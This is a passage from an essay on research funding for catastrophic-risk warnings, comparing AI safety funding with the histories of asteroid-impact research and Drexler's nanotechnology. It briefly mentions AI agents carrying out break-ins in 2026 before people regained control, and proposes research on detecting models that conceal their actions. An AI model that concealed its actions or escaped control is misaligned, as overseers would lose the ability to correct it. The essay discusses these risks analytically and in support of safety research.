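Far more money goes to AI development. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that investment in AI this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, and calls for safety research to keep pace. The thirtieth-largest economy produces roughly $500 billion a year. If AI investment exceeds that, the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table is less than 0.4 per cent of AI investment.

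The two sums cover different things. Much of the investment pays for chips and buildings, while grants mostly pay for people and computing time. The donors' total also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which could be large. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that research on safety and reliability is highly concentrated in a few of these companies. There is also no correct ratio to aim for, since inspecting a bridge costs far less than building one. The comparison shows how small the donors' contribution is, but not how much more money researchers could use well.

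### Broken promises and alarm

AI researchers also had a reason besides ridicule to avoid discussing AI risk, since they feared for their own funding. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that the field had not delivered what its leaders had promised. He argued that methods that worked on small puzzles failed on real problems because the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively. The council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities.

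Lighthill complained about broken promises, not danger. But anyone who warns that machines may overpower people also predicts that machines will become very powerful. If progress then stalled, funders might feel misled again. If progress continued and funders believed the warning, they might restrict the research. A scientist who took the warning seriously could therefore have stayed quiet to protect a laboratory.

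Even supporters of safety research worried about a backlash. When Open Philanthropy made its 2015 grant, one of its reservations was that more attention to the field might lead to "counterproductive regulation", though it expected such grants to reduce that risk overall.

It is unknown how many researchers kept quiet for fear of losing funding, and the company researcher who described this fear to Field and colleagues was talking about other people. The 2009 AI panel wanted to calm the public, which would be consistent with such a fear, but its members also sincerely doubted that machines would run out of control. By 2026 the financial incentive had partly reversed. About half of the 13 funders on Manifund's list were taking applications, and Coefficient complained of "more promising projects than there are people to work on them".

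### Other reasons for the early shortage

Perhaps there was little money before 2015 because there were few people to give it to. The field is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide. But ridicule could have caused the shortage of applicants. Students may have avoided the subject because they expected colleagues to laugh, or because there were no jobs in it, and its reputation may have caused the lack of jobs. The applications of 2015 and 2025 show only that a shortage of applicants could ease quickly once somebody offered money.

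Researchers may also not yet have had problems they could solve. Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, is the largest topic among the conference papers, with 657 of 2,328, followed by training methods for alignment with 457. Many of these papers study large language models, which did not exist in 2005. The 2015 grants offer some support for this explanation. Open Philanthropy thought it too early to say which lines of research would prove relevant, and noted that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. More money ten years earlier might have funded research on kinds of AI that were never built.

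However, early grants that produce no lasting results can still train people who do useful work when better machines arrive. Paul Christiano led one of the 2015 projects and later became head of safety at the US government's AI safety institute. Some problems could also be studied early. In 2009 the AI panel recommended research on verifying how complex systems behave, which did not require a language model.

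The explanation most favorable to the funders is that they made a sound judgment. When machines could barely recognize a cat, a few million dollars probably did more good in medical research than the same sum would have done in superintelligence research. Waiting also helped, because later researchers would know what kind of machine they had to control. On this view, funders were right to spend little before 2012 and more afterwards.

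A low priority can be defended as a sound judgment, though, only if someone weighed the subject first. Public agencies do fund work on rare dangers once they have considered them, as they do with asteroid searches. The 2009 panel came closest to weighing the risk from AI, and it thought a catastrophe unlikely but still wanted more research. The NSF opened its dedicated program fourteen years later. That delay doesn't look like a careful decision to spend nothing, but it doesn't prove that ridicule caused it either, because agencies are slow to set up programs for any new field.

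The timing of funding increases can't distinguish between these explanations. Funding rose after machines learned to recognize images, and again after ChatGPT, as we would expect if funders were responding to evidence. But at the same times, the subject's reputation improved, and there were more problems to study and more applicants. Cold fusion is a clearer case, because public money followed Google's search for it even though the search had found nothing. Reputation can apparently affect research funding without better evidence. It is still unknown how much of the early shortage of AI safety funding it explains.

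A funding agency could measure part of the effect today. It could take real proposals, for example on detecting when a model conceals what it is doing, and write two versions of each with the same methods, staff and budget. One version would present the work as protection against losing control of superintelligence, and the other as a way to make business software more reliable. If the agency assigned the versions to reviewers at random, the difference in scores would measure how much mentioning the larger danger lowered or raised them. For the years before 2015, historians would need to check the agencies' old files to see whether anyone proposed such research and what the reviewers wrote about it.

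## Asteroid impacts and nanotechnology as earlier cases

Participants have already published much of this history for two older warnings. Since the 1980s, astronomers have warned that a large asteroid could hit the Earth, and the engineer Eric Drexler has warned that machines the size of molecules could copy themselves out of control. People ridiculed both warnings. The US government eventually paid for an asteroid search. It also spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology but largely excluded Drexler's own program.

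### The giggle factor

Astronomers called the usual reaction to their warnings about asteroid impacts "the giggle factor". Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's program on near-Earth objects, remembered people laughing and asking when the last impact had been, according to The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). The last impact to do serious damage was in 1908, when an object exploded over an almost empty part of Siberia.

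An impact large enough to threaten civilization is much rarer, but scientists can estimate its frequency. Laboratories dated the Moon rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back, and the number of craters on a surface of known age gives the rate of impacts. Astronomers can also count the asteroids whose orbits cross the Earth's. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, puts the chance of an impact by an object more than one kilometre wide at about 1 in 1,000 per century. Averaged over time, large impacts would kill hundreds of people a year, about as many as some familiar natural disasters, although in almost every year they kill no one.

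The astronomer Clark Chapman took part in much of this history and wanted more money for the search. In 1988 he and his colleague David Morrison submitted a paper to a conference about mass extinctions. The organizers rejected the paper, which was on the present danger from impacts, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs. Chapman and Morrison got space for a poster only after they appealed.

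At least one setback had a cause other than embarrassment. NASA held a workshop on asteroid impacts in 1981 but never released its report. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had been too busy to finish it, although some people suspected that the agency disliked the idea of using nuclear weapons against asteroids.

### A survey named after a novel

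Congress took an interest in asteroid impacts before most of the public had heard of the danger. In 1990, after lobbying by aerospace engineers, a House committee wrote that the chance of a large impact was "extremely small" but the consequences were so great that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat. Huw Price made essentially the same argument about high stakes three decades later. The committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect or destroy them.

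*The Spaceguard Survey*, NASA's study on finding threatening asteroids, appeared in January 1992. It took its name from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), in which people set up a project called Spaceguard after an asteroid devastates northern Italy. NASA's plan called for six telescopes, at a cost of about $50 million plus roughly $10 million a year to run them. Within 25 years, they would find about 90 per cent of the threatening asteroids more than one kilometre wide. Most likely, the survey would show that none of these would hit the Earth in the next century.

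The study on deflection did more damage to the subject's reputation. That same month, weapons researchers and astronomers met at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. The laboratory's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop* covers ways to track, land on, irradiate and destroy an approaching object. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, attended with his colleague Lowell Wood. Very small asteroids burn up in the atmosphere, but Wood had argued that they were a great danger. They resemble missiles, and many participants had come with plans to use "Star Wars" missile defences against them. The organizers kept journalists out, and the press began to ask whether weapons designers wanted a new enemy now that the Cold War was over.

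In her 2007 article *Colliding Worlds*, science communication scholar Felicity Mellor argued that asteroid scientists had described the danger of impacts through fictional narratives in which technology saves the world. Such a story needs a weapon for its ending, and she thought this helped draw the astronomers, despite their worries about weapons in space, into an alliance with weapons researchers.

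The Los Alamos meeting fits Mellor's account, but Congress had asked for a study of how to destroy asteroids, so the astronomers had a separate reason to meet weapons experts. Some astronomers also resisted. Chapman refused to be named as a co-author of the workshop's report, and Carl Sagan warned that a technology for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one toward it. Mellor's criticism is strongest on the proposed remedies. The estimated frequency of impacts is based on craters and telescope observations and doesn't depend on fiction.

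NASA spent much less on the search than the 1992 report had proposed:

| Year | New NASA money proposed in 1992 | Money for asteroid searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $3 million | under $500,000 in new grants |
| 1998 | $8 million | $1.4 million to $1.8 million |
| 2000 | $5 million | about $2 million |

The proposed sums were additions to existing spending, so the real shortfall was larger than it appears in the table. Chapman attributes NASA's reluctance at least partly to the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. But he also reports that Wesley Huntress, the official in charge, saw the search as competition for the basic research he preferred. Chapman's testimony is good evidence that ridicule affected the budget, but it can't show how much NASA would have spent without the ridicule.

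### A comet, a false alarm and two films

In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark spots as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Newsweek (2014) says the impacts alarmed legislators, and they funded the search in response. Chapman describes a slower process. Congress asked NASA for a new plan before the last fragments had hit, but the plan NASA delivered in August 1995 recommended against starting the survey because money was tight. By then the public had lost interest, and Congress held no hearings on the plan.

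Interest revived in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning the next day. A House subcommittee held hearings that May, just before the release of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about impacts. NASA had already adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of asteroids more than one kilometre wide within ten years, but had provided little new money for it. It now promised to roughly double its spending on the search.

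The ridicule continued after the search began. American astronomers still complained about the giggle factor in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. Two years later, in testimony published by SpaceRef (2002), Morrison told Congress that astronomers had found more than half of the large asteroids. They managed this on a small NASA budget partly because the military helped. The alliance that Mellor criticized had brought them bad publicity, but it also gave them telescopes, and in mid-1998 a program that the Defense Department supported was making more than half of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects.

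NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that annual spending on near-Earth objects had grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million. The asteroid explosion that injured more than a thousand people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 explains at most part of this increase, because the budget had already reached about $20 million in 2012.

By 2025 governments had procedures for warnings about asteroid impacts. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, describe 2024 YR4, an asteroid discovered in December 2024 that initially seemed to have a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Because this was above 1 per cent, an international warning network issued a formal notice, and observatories kept tracking the asteroid. The estimate rose to about 3 per cent in February 2025. Milligan (2025) reports in *Why we are so scared of space* that it had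 fallen to about 0.001 per cent by mid-March.

It is normal for such an estimate to rise before it falls. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earths long that includes the Earth. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 33 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to almost zero. Kendal and colleagues think the episode shows that international agreements need to be ready before the next threat.

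### Drexler, Smalley and grey goo

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularized the word "nanotechnology". He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules together precisely. If one machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion after ten hours (36 doublings). "Grey goo" is the scenario in which such machines consume the Earth's resources. They could multiply this fast only while they had enough energy and raw material. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) points out that somebody would also have to design them to do it.

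Drexler thought the United States and its allies should pursue the research vigorously because others might abuse it. In the same book, he warned that replicating assemblers and "thinking machines" both threatened life on Earth.

His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for helping to discover a new form of carbon. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduces the letters in which they argued:

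1. Smalley had objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go.
2. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build things without them.
3. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they could never make steel or a silicon crystal.
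4. Drexler said that his machines would contain no enzymes. They would work like tiny factories, with conveyors and positioning devices to bring the right molecules together.
5. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love.

Smalley had identified a real gap, since Drexler could not point to a working machine. But he was wrong to treat Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an admission that the idea was impossible. Drexler was also no longer defending the machines that had frightened people. He wrote that his factories would involve no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", though the factories could build more factories. Even if Drexler was right about the chemistry, grey goo would not necessarily be likely.

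Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had just read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. He was also a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology program and believed that talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support. His chemical arguments have to be judged separately from his interest in the program, as an AI executive's arguments have to be judged separately from the executive's interests.

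Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that Drexler and Smalley were both doing boundary-work, trying to determine what counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it. They think the magazine that published the two men's letters and similar media also helped turn a complicated set of uncertainties into a fight between irreconcilable views. Readers had to choose between Smalley, the Nobel laureate, and Drexler, the visionary, when it would have been more useful to ask which reactions to test first.

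### Nanotechnology's money

The National Science Foundation's first program devoted to nanotechnology had about $6 million in 1991. President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and federal spending on the field grew from less than $500 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion in 2010. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the date of the magazine issue that carried the Drexler–Smalley letters.

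An earlier House version of the bill called for a study of Drexler's kind of manufacturing and mentioned "self-replication". The final law ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", the process by which molecules arrange themselves into structures. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes Mark Modzelewski, a spokesman for the industry's NanoBusiness Alliance, as saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Drexler co-founded the institute, so it had reason to publicize the insult, but the change in the bill is a matter of public record.

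The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians still thought they were investing in Drexler's vision. One House Democrat spoke of making materials "atom by atom" during the debates of 2003, but this is weak evidence of support for Drexler because the government had used the same phrase in the title of its own brochure.

Ridicule is only one possible reason for Drexler's exclusion. The physicist Richard Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, calls it a serious mistake to write Drexler out of the field's history. But he thinks *Engines of Creation* gave laboratories few specific details to base research on. Chemists and physicists already had established projects, and they relabelled many of them as nanotechnology when money became available. Businesses and government agencies promoted the field as an investment opportunity. Much of the money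 might therefore have gone to the same laboratories even if nobody had ridiculed Drexler.

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the feasibility of Eric Drexler's ideas about molecular manufacturing in 2006. It identified no specific flaw in his calculations but did not think they could reliably predict what the machines would do. It recommended funding experiments that could link his abstract models to real results. Evidently some research could have tested the disputed ideas, so a lack of suitable projects can't fully explain why they received so little funding.

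Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* suggests that Drexler's supporters may have contributed to the hostility. They sought a popular audience before doing much technical work and were dismissive of established chemists, who then worked to keep them out. According to the study, it is very uncertain how much this mattered, and doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the field's slow growth.

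### Comparison with AI

Four differences could help explain why asteroid research gained official support and Drexler's program did not:

| | Asteroid impacts | Self-replicating nanomachines | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable frequency | Yes | No | No |
| Visible event | Comet impacts on Jupiter in 1994 | None | Break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which show only part of the danger |
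| Agreed mechanism | Yes | No | Only for some steps |
| Industry with an interest in the answer | No industry makes asteroids, but weapons laboratories could gain from alarm | Companies could lose from alarm | Companies could gain or lose from alarm |

A measurable frequency helped astronomers compare impacts with floods and earthquakes, but it didn't end the ridicule. Funding doesn't require one either, since AI safety now receives far more money than the asteroid search did in the 1990s. A measurable frequency mainly helps people resolve disagreements. A few more weeks of observations could settle doubts about the 3 per cent impact estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4, but no similar observations can test a 3 per cent estimate of extinction from AI.

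The comet let people watch a catastrophe on another planet. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened on Earth but showed much less of what a catastrophe would look like, because people regained control. Even the comet held the public's attention for only about a year, so the alarm in Congress after the break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation may not last either.

The physical mechanism of an asteroid impact is uncontroversial, because the asteroid's mass and speed determine its energy. Drexler and Smalley, by contrast, disagreed about whether an assembler was even possible. AI falls between these cases. Researchers can reproduce a model's harmful behavior in a test, but they disagree about whether more capable systems would permanently escape control. AI systems already exist and are improving quickly, so a critic can't dismiss them as impossible, as Smalley dismissed assemblers.

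Nanotechnology shows that a young industry can have a financial reason to call a danger science fiction. The industry's spokesman treated Drexler's vision as an embarrassment, and its most famous scientist feared that the vision would reduce public support for the field. Some AI executives warn about the dangers of AI themselves, but the nanotechnology case is evidence against the idea that companies generally welcome frightening claims about their products.

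### The problem of choosing cases by outcome

Neither the asteroid case nor the nanotechnology case shows how often ridiculed warnings turn out to be right. Suppose scientists laughed at 200 warnings in 1980, and 10 of them, or 5 per cent, were sound. A writer who collected only famous vindications would report a success rate of 100 per cent, and one who collected only famous blunders would report zero.

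People retell the asteroid story partly because measurements supported the astronomers, and Drexler's partly because the quarrel was bitter. Few histories cover warnings that scientists laughed at and everyone then forgot. Open Philanthropy chose its cases mainly for their resemblance to early AI risk research and the quality of the sources. That is a sensible way to look for lessons about building a field, but it can't show how often such efforts succeed.

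A better study would start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every danger described in one funder's applications from 1985. Researchers would record which dangers reviewers had ridiculed, then check what happened to all of them. They would still have to decide what counts as a correct warning. No large asteroid has hit the Earth since 1980, and the Spaceguard planners expected to find none on course to hit it, yet the danger was real. A warning that a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening isn't wrong just because the disaster doesn't happen.

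Two cases are also too few to show which of the four differences mattered. Giant volcanic eruptions would make a useful third case because geologists can estimate their frequency from old deposits and broadly agree on how they happen, but nobody alive has seen one. Comparing research budgets for eruptions and asteroids might help show how much difference a visible event makes.
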